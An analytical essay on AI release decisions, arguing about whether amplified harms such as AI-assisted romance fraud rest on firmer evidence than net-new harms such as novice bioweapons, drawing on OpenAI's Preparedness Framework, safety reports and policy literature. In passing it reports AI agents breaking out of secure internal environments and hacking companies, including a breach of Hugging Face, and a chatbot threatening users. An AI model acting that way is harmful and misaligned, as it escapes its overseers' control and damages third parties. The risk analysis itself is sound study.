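# Why AI-Amplified Harms Are Also Hypothetical When a New Model Is Released

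## What a release decision asks, and two meanings of "measurable"

A release decision is a developer's choice about whether to make a new artificial intelligence (AI) model available, to whom, and with which safeguards. A model that helps a programmer or a biologist may also help a criminal, so the developer has to weigh the harms that release might cause. People who debate these decisions tend to sort the possible harms into two groups. An amplified harm already happens without AI, but AI makes it more frequent, cheaper to carry out or more damaging. A net-new harm could not happen in that form, at that scale, through that actor or at that cost without advanced AI. Amplified harms are generally seen as measurable, and net-new harms as speculative.

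Romance fraud is an amplified harm. A swindler poses as a suitor online, wins the victim's trust over weeks of messages and then asks for money. Swindlers did this long before language models existed, but a model can write the messages faster, in languages the swindler does not speak, and to more people at once. The usual example of a net-new harm is a novice making a biological weapon that they could not have made without a model's help.

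Romance fraud has a harm record, the complaints, incident reports, surveys and account bans that document harm that has already occurred, but a novice's AI-assisted weapon has no comparable record. Even a good record is limited on the day a new model is released, because it has a reporting lag, the time between a harmful event and its appearance in a published figure, and because it describes models that people have already used. Applying the record to the new model requires extrapolation, which means inferring what a new model will do from evidence about earlier models, test settings or other populations. That inference depends on a bridging assumption, for example that criminals will use the new model much as they used the last one.

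### Who decides, and on what evidence

In 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made a release decision of this kind about a model called GPT-6 Astra. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the higher of its two danger ratings, for cybersecurity. It paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls. By September 1, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did reach Critical, and that the safeguards it had added reduced the risk enough for release. It released the model on September 3.

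OpenAI gave a limited set of organizations access to GPT-6 Astra first, with paying subscribers and software developers to follow within days, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At the start, OpenAI limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. This comes close to a staged release, in which a developer opens a model to a small group first and widens access as evidence comes in.

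OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's rules for such decisions. Staff compile a report on what the model can do and, if it is capable enough to require one, a second report on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of senior staff, reads the reports and can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards too weak and propose other conditions. OpenAI's leadership then decides, and a board committee oversees the process. Outsiders can also influence the result. Before launching its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI previewed them to the US government and, at the government's request, opened them first to a small group of trusted partners.

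Most of the evidence comes from capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, usually before release, and don't measure the harm that follows in the world. Some of them try to measure uplift, which is how much having the model improves a person's success at a task. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find ways to get more out of it. Other tests check how well the safeguards hold up when someone tries to get around them. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose.

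Outside testers also contribute, on a tight schedule. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, got access to a later model on October 26 and delivered its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17 (SecureBio, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026).

However much data this file holds, it cannot include a count of harm from public use of the new model, because the public has not used it. The closest evidence would be an accident in testing, like the one that same summer in which another unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

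What the decision turns on is added harm:

added harm = expected harm with release − expected harm without release

Both terms concern the future. Fraud that would happen either way appears in both and cancels out, so even a careful count of last year's total losses is not an estimate of added harm. A related concept is marginal risk, the risk a model adds relative to a stated baseline, such as the world before AI or the models already available. The choice of baseline can change the answer considerably.

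### OpenAI's five criteria

The current version of the Preparedness Framework dates from April 15, 2025. OpenAI uses it to follow three areas of capability closely: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability of AI to speed up AI research. To qualify as one of these "Tracked Categories", a capability must create a risk that meets five criteria:

1. Plausible. OpenAI can identify a causal path by which frontier AI leads to a severe harm.
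2. Measurable. OpenAI can build or adopt capability evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe. The harm would mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
4. Net new. Without frontier AI, people using existing tools could not cause this harm, or could not cause it on the same scale, at the same cost or through the same kind of actor. OpenAI gives the tools available as of 2021 as its example.
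5. Instantaneous or irremediable. People feel the harm at once, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

The novice's biological weapon meets all five criteria. Romance fraud may not meet the third, severity. No single swindle comes close to the threshold, and it is harder to say whether a whole wave of them might, since OpenAI doesn't specify a period over which to add up losses or which losses to count together. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for European and Californian law published in May 2026, sets a much lower threshold. Its definition of systemic risk includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, but those must arise from a single incident, and thousands of separate frauds would not easily count as one.

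OpenAI does not appear to have changed the five criteria since. When it published the companion document, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, after the Hugging Face breach and the first alarming results from Astra, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described a rewrite already in progress. No successor seems to have come out by early December. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for its November models, is organized around the same three categories. OpenAI rated both models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier*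 (2026).

### Net new as a matter of degree

OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, within each tracked category. A High capability significantly increases the risk from existing ways of causing severe harm, while a Critical capability brings a meaningful risk of a qualitatively new way, with no ready precedent. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the 2025 version, says more briefly that High capabilities "could amplify existing pathways" and Critical ones could open "unprecedented new pathways".

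A model that reaches the High threshold needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out which safeguards would be sufficient for a Critical model, and it committed to halting further development until it had specified them. It expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but Astra seems to have reached that level before the update.

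In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help, beyond what unlimited access to the tools of 2021 would provide, in creating a *known* biological or chemical threat. Critical requires more, such as enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat. The usual example of a net-new harm, a novice with a known pathogen, therefore falls under High, the level that OpenAI describes as amplifying what already exists. OpenAI associates that threshold with an increase in the "likelihood and frequency" of attacks. Its High threshold for cybersecurity also concerns the volume of existing kinds of attack.

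This is consistent with the fourth criterion, which covers scale, actor and cost, so harm from a known pathogen can count as net new if the person making it could not have done so before. But the same reasoning applies to fraud. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crew of ten could keep 300 victims in conversation in 2021 and can manage 300,000 with a new model. Romance fraud is centuries old, but ten people could not have defrauded 300,000 others at once with the tools of 2021, so on OpenAI's wording that outcome counts as net new. If the model had raised the number from 300 to 400, hardly anyone would want to call the result net new, though read literally the wording might cover this case too. The boundary is a matter of degree, and OpenAI gives no figure at which an amplified harm becomes net new. It is hard to see how it could give one that was not arbitrary. Ordinary fraud stays out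 of the tracked categories mostly because it does not meet the bar for severity.

Because the comparison is with 2021, a crime that first became possible with a 2024 model, and that police have since recorded many times, would still be net new by this definition. So a net new harm may already have happened, even if the best-known examples have not.

### Two meanings of "measurable"

Under OpenAI's second criterion, a risk is "measurable" if someone can build a test of the relevant capability. In debates about fraud, the word usually means that someone has counted the harm, in complaints or in money lost. The two senses are easy to confuse, but a harm can be measurable in one sense without being measurable in the other.

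The biological weapon is an example. For one test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 laboratory procedures they had personally used, introduced realistic mistakes, and described the failed results. The model had to work out what had gone wrong, across 156 questions. Twelve experts took the same test, and OpenAI set its warning threshold at the score of the 80th-percentile expert, 36.4%. Astra scored above it. This is measurement by any ordinary standard, but it measures skill at troubleshooting laboratory work, not how many people a weapon would kill or how likely anyone is to attempt an attack. OpenAI acknowledges this gap. It calls several of its other biology tests proxies, and says of one, which concerns a well-studied human protein, that predicting the protein's behavior is not itself a biological threat.

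Fraud is close to the reverse case. It has a record of harm, but the framework no longer has a threshold for persuasion, the capability behind much of it. OpenAI tracked persuasion in the first version, from December 2023, and removed it in April 2025, saying that the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of them needed society-wide solutions. It said it would keep studying its models' persuasive abilities, restrict the models' use in political campaigning, and investigate influence operations after the fact.

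The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument "entirely unpersuasive". He accepted that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but did not think this relieved OpenAI of responsibility. He pointed to the old Critical threshold, which described content persuasive enough to get almost anyone to act on a belief. His objection is particularly strong against the first reason, because even if a model is unlikely to become that persuasive, the harm from one that did would not obviously be small.

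The 2026 companion document brings back part of the subject as "harmful manipulation", with influence operations and election interference as the main concerns. In it, OpenAI suggests that monitoring after release may deal with such risks better than testing beforehand. On the day Astra came out, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) briefly mentioned fraud as an example of a harmful request that the model handles more safely than its predecessor did. Tests of that kind show how a model responds to difficult requests, but not how much fraud people will commit with it. In the system card, OpenAI also cautions that error rates on its deliberately hard test conversations do not represent average use.

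The result is a little odd, because the thresholds that can delay a release concern harms that mostly haven't been counted, while the harm with the long record has no threshold. OpenAI addresses part of this in a footnote to the Preparedness Framework. It writes that past deployments are an important source of information about existing risks, but that net-new risks may call for significant safeguards against harms "that have never been realized". OpenAI thus accepts that the evidence differs between the two kinds of harm, but doesn't treat the absence of past cases as a reason to delay safeguards. The footnote doesn't settle how much past deployments reveal about a model that hasn't been deployed yet, and people disagree about that.

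One view is that forecasts of amplified harms rest on firmer evidence than forecasts of net-new ones, because a forecaster can start from counted cases and estimate how much the new model will change that number. Another is that every harm is a forecast on release day, because all the counts describe earlier models and nobody has yet observed what the new one will add, for either fraud or weapons. A third is that the developer can replace part of the forecast with measurement by opening the model to a few users, recording what they do with it, and widening access as the results come in.

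## The view that amplified harms rest on firmer evidence

People who think that estimates of amplified harm rest on firmer evidence accept that these estimates are forecasts. They base their view on the forecasts' starting point.

Victims of romance fraud have described what happened to them, investigators know the methods, and police have arrested some of the offenders. A forecaster can also estimate the base rate, the number of cases in an ordinary year, from sources such as the complaints that the FBI collects, and then adjust that number for the new model. The bridging assumption is modest too, since it only requires that people who already use AI to commit fraud keep doing so with a better model.

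A forecaster of the novice's weapon has no existing figure to adjust, so they have to reason through a chain of steps. The novice has to want to do it, get useful help from the model despite its safeguards, obtain equipment and regulated materials, carry out difficult laboratory procedures, and release the result where it will do harm. The forecaster has to estimate the chances of the later steps without any recorded case of a novice completing them with a model's help.

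Suppose a country has 100,000 romance frauds a year, and forecasters disagree about whether a new model will raise that by 2% or by 30%. Their estimates range from 2,000 to 30,000 extra cases, a factor of 15. Then suppose the weapon takes five steps, and forecasters put the chance of each step, given that the earlier ones succeeded, between 10% and 30%. Multiplying the five low figures gives 1 in 100,000, and multiplying the five high ones gives about 1 in 400, a factor of 243. The true range might be narrower, because errors at different steps can offset each other, or wider, because forecasters may have missed a step or a shortcut.

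A factor of 15 is imprecise, but a year later someone can count the frauds and see which forecaster came closer, even if they then have to argue about how much of the change was due to the model. The weapon forecasters will most likely see no attack, whichever of them was right, so they will learn very little.

### Documented harms and uncertain ones

The most authoritative support for the contrast comes from the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review with more than 100 expert contributors and an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organizations. In its second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) distinguish frontier AI risks that are "already materialising, with documented harms" from others that are more uncertain but could be severe. They write that harms from AI-generated media and cybersecurity vulnerabilities now have "robust empirical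 evidence" behind them, but that for other risks, particularly ones that depend on future capabilities, researchers rely on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory.

Research on biological weapons is an example of that second kind of evidence. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which one model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols, but they also write that it is still hard to say how much material barriers hinder someone who wants a weapon. International treaties and national security laws limit what researchers can test directly, so they often study harmless stand-ins, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and then have to argue that the results also apply to weapons.

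For cyber threats, Bengio and colleagues went further than a simple division and graded how much AI had probably contributed to each recent trend:

| Threat | Trend between 2024 and 2025 | AI's likely part, according to Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and deepfakes | Rising; one source reports 32% more identity-based attacks in the first half of 2025 | Very likely contributed |
| Influence operations | Steady at a high level | Likely contributed |
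| Theft of data and credentials | Rising; one source reports 87% more ransomware attacks on industrial organizations in a year | Limited, and probably secondary to other factors |
| Developing attacks and exploiting new flaws | Rising | Contributed, but probably secondary to other factors |

These grades support the view in one respect, because they show that experts can describe AI's part in an existing crime specifically, based on cases in which investigators found criminals using AI. No one could fill in the same table for novices making weapons. Bengio and colleagues also found that AI had so far mostly sped up or scaled existing methods of attack and had not created new kinds, which supports forecasting from the record.

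But the table also shows that the size of an increase is not a measure of how much AI contributed. The 87% increase is in a category where AI probably played a secondary part, while influence operations, where it likely mattered more, held steady. This comparison is rough because the figures measure different things. Separating AI's share from the background trend in crime is known to be difficult, and Bengio and colleagues add that some of the apparent growth in attacks may only reflect better detection.

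Everyone agrees that people use AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that systematic data on the prevalence and severity of these harms "remains limited". Most of the evidence comes from incident databases and journalism, and victims, including companies, may stay silent out of embarrassment. There are a few better measurements, such as a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said that someone had made intimate images of them without their consent. But Bengio and colleagues found little expert consensus on how common AI-enabled extortion is.

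So the base rate that the argument depends on is often missing, or is only a count of reports. People who hold the view can reasonably reply that an undercount still gives a minimum, and that if victims stay silent at about the same rate each year, a forecaster can estimate the percentage change without knowing the true total. This estimate is less reliable if the new model changes who reports. A victim who never realizes that the suitor was a swindler will not file a complaint, and more convincing messages could make such victims more common.

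A risk can also go from uncertain to documented within months. Bengio and colleagues, who covered evidence published before December 2025, knew of no AI system that had carried out a cyberattack from start to finish in the real world. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) recount in *AISN #79* that by the summer of 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. A forecaster who treated autonomous attacks as speculative in February would have described the existing evidence accurately but been poorly prepared for July.

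### The demand for evidence of marginal risk

Some researchers have turned the preference for observed evidence into a test that any claim about AI risk should pass. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) is about models whose weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, anyone can download. Critics had warned that criminals could use such models for scams, hacking and weapons. Kapoor and colleagues asked what these models add to the existing risk from closed models and older tools such as web search.

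Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing the marginal risk of open models. An analyst should name the threat and who is behind it, describe the risk that exists without open models, describe the existing defenses, give evidence of marginal risk, consider how easily society could defend against any new risk, and state the uncertainties and assumptions. They then applied the steps to seven published studies, one for each type of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six.

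One of the six was a 2023 paper by Julian Hazell on spear phishing, in which an attacker tailors an email to a particular person to trick them into opening a malicious link or giving away information. The paper showed that language models can help write such emails at scale. Kapoor and colleagues credited it with identifying the threat and the existing risk, but found nothing in it on existing defenses, marginal risk or uncertainties. An email still has to get past filters, which look for phishing whether a person or a machine wrote it, and the recipient still has to fall for it. Showing that a model can write the email therefore doesn't show that more people will lose money. Kapoor and colleagues added that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily flawed, though it does not show on its own that the risk has gone up.

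The biological example is similar. An open model can give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but much of that information is already on the internet, so researchers who agree on what the model does can still disagree about whether it is dangerous.

The test does not separate well-evidenced amplified harms from speculative net-new ones. Spear phishing is an amplified harm with a long record, yet the study of it failed the test. A record of past harm helps with the second of the six steps, which covers the risk that exists without the new model. The fourth step requires evidence of added harm, which a long history of phishing does not provide.

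In their own analysis, Kapoor and colleagues did find that open models posed a considerable marginal risk for fake intimate images. People had made such images with Photoshop for years, and one automated service on the messaging app Telegram had already produced over 100,000 sexualized images of women. But open models could be adapted to depict a specific person, and non-experts could then use them easily. Kapoor and colleagues cited real incidents with "clear, demonstrated harm". This evidence is strong, but it came from about two years of people using the models, so developers could not have had it before release. Kapoor and colleagues also point out that developers cannot take open weights back.

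Kapoor and colleagues' other worked example was the automated search for software flaws, where they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low. Attackers had long used automated tools for this, defenders could use the new models too, and the researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open ones. They wrote that their judgment assumed no dramatic change in the balance between attack and defense as models improved. According to Bengio and colleagues, one developer had reported by November 2025 that an attacker used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of an intrusion. The case suggests that a judgment of "currently low" needs checking again with each generation, though it does not refute a finding about open models, because the attacker used the developer's own service.

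### "If and then"

The complaint about speculative harm is older than the debate over language models. In the 2000s, ethicists were writing about what nanotechnology might one day do to people, such as expanding their minds with brain implants or ending ageing. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, accused many of them of opening a sentence with "if" and a remote technical possibility, and by the second half treating that possibility as a fact that required action now.

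Nordmann's clearest example concerns immortality. If people could conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was a kind of murder. Nordmann described how this turns into the claim that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder. People who make that claim have dropped the "if" without finding out whether conquering ageing is likely. He called this foreshortening the conditional. He also thought it wasteful, because ethical concern is a scarce resource, and people who devote it to incredible futures have less left for technologies that are already changing lives.

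The corresponding mistake in a release decision would be to go from "if this model can take a novice all the way to a weapon, thousands may die" to "releasing this model may kill thousands" without checking what the model can do or what else the novice would need. People argue like this, and Nordmann's criticism of them is fair.

Nordmann also gave an example in which the speculation started from measurements. Paralyzed patients were using a brain implant to spell out words, at 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits a minute four years later. According to the draft minutes of a workshop, the implants might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Nordmann objected that choosing letters through concentration is not an early stage of transmitting thoughts, so the trend, though real, did not support the forecast in the minutes. The example suggests that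 starting from a measured figure does not make a forecast safe. A forecaster who extrapolates from last year's fraud losses can also leave unstated the assumption that the next model will affect fraud in the way the last one did.

Nordmann did not reject all forecasts. He contrasted the enhancement debate with global warming, where the forecast needed no scientific breakthrough, and where politicians and the public had satisfied themselves that the trend was real or highly plausible before looking for remedies. He thought the person raising the alarm bore the burden of proof, and he criticized the philosopher Nick Bostrom for reversing it. One of his examples was Bostrom's argument that people should take the possibility of human-level AI by 2050 seriously because nobody could rule it out.

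That example is less convincing now. Less than twenty years later, Bengio and colleagues wrote that leading AI systems pass licensing exams in law and medicine and answer doctoral-level science questions as well as specialists do. Nordmann was right that "we can't rule it out" is weak evidence. But his advice to set aside incredible futures depends on someone's sense of what is credible, and in this case that sense was a poor guide.

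His criticism also applies less strongly to a release decision than to the ethics of immortality, because the model exists and the developer can test it. Nordmann looks favorably on extrapolating from present conditions without assuming a breakthrough. A developer who asks whether a finished model would help someone with a known pathogen is doing something close to that. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about what people would do with the model, which is also uncertain for fraud.

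In a 2008 reply to Nordmann, the philosopher Rebecca Roache argued that if ethicists avoided every scenario that seemed too speculative, science would have to proceed without ethical guidance, and some of the most important ethical projects would become impossible. She thought the focus on speculation was a distraction. In her view, people should concentrate on whatever does most to protect or promote what is valuable, which may mean considering an unlikely event if the stakes are high enough. To illustrate with invented numbers, a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths is an expected loss of 100 lives, more than the 45 expected from a 90% chance of 50 deaths.

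Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, repeated the warning against "speculative ethics", and in a sense both sides were right. Roache's point is about how much attention a harm deserves, so someone could accept it and still think the evidence on fraud is better. But her method needs a probability. If the probability for the weapon could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 400, the expected loss is uncertain by the same factor of 250. The calculation may then not settle which harm deserves more attention, though it does stop anyone from treating an unknown probability as zero.

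### What a high bar leaves out

Critics of "evidence-based AI policy" fear, roughly, that governments will treat unknown risks as if they were zero. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he called for rules based on "empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress who had urged him to veto it wrote that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. The same year, seventeen researchers, including Bommasani and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, argued that policymakers should hold risks to a high evidentiary standard if they want to adopt "highly committal" policies.

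Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that such a standard is not neutral, because evidence accumulates unevenly. Researchers can study some effects of AI much more easily than others. For example, they can fairly easily find openly hostile statements about a group of people in a language model's output and train the model not to make them, but its choice of words may still show subtler prejudice. Companies also decide what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes.

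Casper and colleagues argue that past evidence is the poorest guide to harms without precedent. Their example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed on the tenth. Those flights were real evidence, and they helped persuade engineers to discount warnings. If an AI disaster of that kind is possible, the safety record will look good until it happens.

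Casper and colleagues print the 2024 letter from members of Congress next to two older statements and invite readers to guess which is which. In 1965 a cancer doctor testifying on tobacco told Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer wrote that the science of climate change was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". Casper and colleagues also note that five of the seventeen researchers had company ties that the article did not disclose, although a later version mentioned unlisted affiliations in general terms.

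The two historical cases do not support the argument equally well. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so interested parties were denying good evidence about a harm that was killing people at the time. The tobacco case shows that people can abuse a demand for proof even when a harm is well documented, but the demand isn't wrong just because tobacco companies once made it.

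Climate change is closer to the present problem, since scientists predicted much of the damage before anyone could measure it. Seventeen years after Singer, Nordmann chose it as his model of a forecast that people were right to believe. He and Casper and colleagues can both be right about it, because the forecast eventually met a high standard of evidence, but emissions continued while people waited. Bengio and colleagues call this tension the "evidence dilemma," in which policymakers who act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, published through the United Nations in July 2026, states more bluntly that clear evidence may come only after the chance to use it has passed.

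### The defenders' answer, and whether it concerns release

Defenders of evidence-based policy have since made clear that they do not want governments simply to wait. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by many of the same researchers, argues that policy should help to generate evidence as well as follow it. When experts disagree about a risk, the paper argues, policymakers have reason to look for ways to get evidence faster. Stanford HAI's article about the paper, *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, adds that governments should help scientists form a consensus, including on areas of uncertainty.

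Casper and colleagues want something similar. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive regulation. They argue for process regulation and list fifteen measures that would produce evidence, including registration of models, risk assessments by developers and outsiders, monitoring after release, and reports of serious incidents. Bommasani, Kapoor and Casper all later joined the writing group for the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. The two camps still differ mainly in how much proof they think a government needs before it restricts something, and in how far they trust the people asking for more.

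Most of this exchange is about laws, and only part of it applies to the release of a particular model. The point about uneven evidence applies. A developer will have more evidence about harms that are easy to test for or have happened before, so a committee that judges harms by the amount of evidence will underrate the others. The argument for process regulation applies less directly, because it concerns how evidence is produced and doesn't settle what the developer should do after reviewing it. Withholding a model limits what happens to the system, so it resembles the substantive measures on which Casper and colleagues concede that weak evidence can count against acting.

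Kapoor and colleagues state that their six steps are not a complete framework for release decisions. The steps do not include a way to weigh benefits against risks, an estimate of what society loses if a developer withholds a model, or any allowance for dangers nobody has thought of.

Companies keep releasing models while a legislature waits for more evidence, but a model stays unreleased while its developer waits. The developer can still release it later, though the delay has some downside for the developer and for the people who would have benefited. If highly committal steps require strong evidence, then whoever says an open-weight model is safe must provide that evidence, because the release is the committal step. This is less clear for a closed model, because the developer can restrict access after release, though it cannot undo harm that has already happened.

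## The view that every harm is a forecast on release day

People who want more evidence before governments act on AI often complain that nobody can check predictions about the worst harms against experience. Casper and colleagues quote one such complaint: "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions." Someone who thinks that every harm is a forecast on release day would reply that the developer has no data on fraud with the new model either, because nobody has committed any yet. Their argument goes like this:

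1. A release decision turns on added harm, the difference that this particular model would make.
2. On release day the public has not used the model, so it has no harm record.
3. The figures in existing harm records come from earlier models, which earlier users turned against earlier defenses.
4. Anyone who applies those figures to the new model needs a bridging assumption, and the figures alone cannot show that the assumption is true.
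5. An estimate of the new model's added harm is therefore a forecast, whichever type of harm it concerns.

No prominent researcher seems to have defended the whole argument, but several publications contain parts of it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes AI's effects on society as hard to assess, partly because such assessment is by nature about the future. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes a point about tests similar to the fourth premise. What users type depends on their own choices, the model's earlier replies and the design of the product, so a claim about how often a model will perform well in use requires "substantive assumptions connecting evaluation data to future interactions".

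The baseline in the first premise can be challenged. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns of a "boiling frog" problem, in which each new model adds only a little to existing risk but the additions accumulate. In a hypothetical case where each of ten releases raised fraud by 10%, fraud would reach about 2.6 times its original level, although no single release looked alarming. A developer therefore has reason to consider total risk as well as added harm. But total risk after release also lies in the future, so the conclusion still holds.

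The third premise leaves out the developer's own tests, which are about the new model. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists inferring real-world harm from test results among the problems researchers still find difficult. If the weights are open, users can also change the model after release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that users can weaken a model's safeguards by training it further, so comparing the model with existing tools on release day doesn't establish how much harm may follow.

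Predicting how much the same gangs will defraud the same country a year later can still be extrapolation. In *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?*, the philosopher Khosrowi (2021) says that the two populations in an extrapolation can consist of the same individuals at different times, and that what matters is whether they differ in ways that affect the result.

### Attempts, success and loss

A simple formula makes it easier to see what the record contributes to a forecast:

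harm = attempts × success rate × loss per success

Suppose, using invented numbers, that scammers made 100,000 attempts last year, 2% succeeded, and each success cost the victim $1,000. Then suppose that a new model increases attempts by 50% and raises the success rate to 3%.

| | Last year | With the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Success rate | 2% | 3% |
| Loss per success | $1,000 | $1,000 |
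| Total harm | $2 million | $4.5 million |

If nothing else would have changed, the added harm is $2.5 million. The record shows the $2 million but neither of the two changes, which account for all of the added harm. Either change alone would add $1 million, but together they add $2.5 million because the extra attempts also succeed more often.

Forecasters who agree completely about last year could still make very different forecasts. If one expects attempts to rise by 10% with no change in the success rate, and another expects attempts to double and the success rate to reach 4%, their estimates of added harm are $200,000 and $6 million, a factor of 30. Better data on last year would not reduce this difference unless it also showed how swindlers respond to better models. The loss per success could also rise or fall. Swindlers who can chat with anyone at almost no cost may start targeting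 poorer victims. If the loss per success were $600, the total in the table would be $2.7 million instead of $4.5 million.

Risk analysts use more detailed versions of this formula. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) breaks the risk of a spear-phishing attack on a large company into the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chances of success at three steps, and the damage. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of this kind, for crimes ranging from amateur phishing to state espionage.

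Murray and colleagues could estimate the level of harm without AI from historical rates, case studies, and data from police and security companies. They had no comparable evidence for how AI would change that level, so they asked experts. Nine cybersecurity specialists considered ransomware attacks on small businesses, in which criminals lock a company's files, steal data and demand payment. The researchers showed them hacking tasks of increasing difficulty from two published tests. For each task, the specialists assumed that an AI system could solve it, then estimated the number of attackers, how often they would try, their chance of success and the damage they would do.

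The specialists disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the tasks got harder. Murray and colleagues point out that a probability can't exceed 1, which may explain some of the difference. They then repeated the exercise with language models in the role of experts. In some cases, the human estimates of the increase in total risk were more than ten times as large as the model estimates. They advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions for now.

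Even in cybercrime, where records are relatively good, the study used data to estimate the level of harm but relied on judgment to estimate how much AI would change it. The estimate of the level was also somewhat uncertain, because attackers reveal little about their failures, so the number of attempts is often a guess, and ransom payments vary widely from year to year. A forecast of harm without the new model is therefore uncertain too. The study is also hard to apply directly to a release decision. It compares AI-assisted crime with a world in which criminals have practically no useful AI, whereas real criminals already have the previous model, and it assumes that attackers get full use of the AI system, as if it had no safeguards.

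The same kind of calculation works for a biological weapon, counting people who try instead of attempts and deaths instead of dollars. Murray, Barrett and colleagues designed the method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) for cyberattacks, biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control over AI. They write that there is little data on harm from AI to check such models against. The one exception they mention is biological weapons, because the lack of attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on the risk.

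So the absence of attacks is also evidence about how often they happen. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a country has gone 20 years without an attack. If attacks came at random at an average rate of 0.15 a year, the chance of 20 years without one would be about 5%, so a much higher rate is hard to believe. But this limit applies to years when people had earlier tools. If novices failed because they could not fix their mistakes in the laboratory, and a new model can fix them, those years are weak evidence of what comes next. Someone forecasting weapons attacks, like someone forecasting fraud, therefore has a number from the past and must assume how much the new model will change it.

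### Road deaths and the charge of proving too much

Next year's road deaths are hypothetical in the same sense as the harms from a newly released model. None of them has happened, and a planner who uses earlier years' figures to predict them is making an assumption. Yet nobody calls road deaths speculative, and a transport minister who refused to plan for them on those grounds would look foolish. A critic could say that calling every harm a forecast is correct but useless if the word applies equally to road deaths and to a weapon built by a novice.

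The obvious reply is that roads change little from one year to the next, whereas a developer releases a new model because it is different. According to Reiss (2017), a difference between two systems matters for extrapolation if it concerns a feature responsible for the causal relation. A difference in digestion, for example, matters when predicting whether a substance that poisons one species will poison another. Next year's drivers will be mostly the same people in mostly the same cars, so the features that cause accidents will hardly have changed. But a new model may be better at writing, planning and holding a conversation, which are the abilities it would use to help a swindler.

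The comparison with total road deaths is also slightly unfair, because a release decision is about the effect of a change. A closer parallel is a government that wants to raise the speed limit. It may predict next year's deaths quite well under the present limit but struggle to predict how many more the new limit would cause. It would probably look at countries that had raised theirs and ask whether their roads were similar enough to its own. A developer deciding whether to release a model has to make a similar extrapolation.

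The reply works better for some releases than for others. A slightly improved version of an existing model may offer scammers nothing new, although a lower price could still increase the number of attempts. Much of what makes fraud possible lies outside the model, such as lonely people, careless banks and accounts for moving the money. These may change slowly, so the record of past fraud is a reasonable guide to that part of the forecast.

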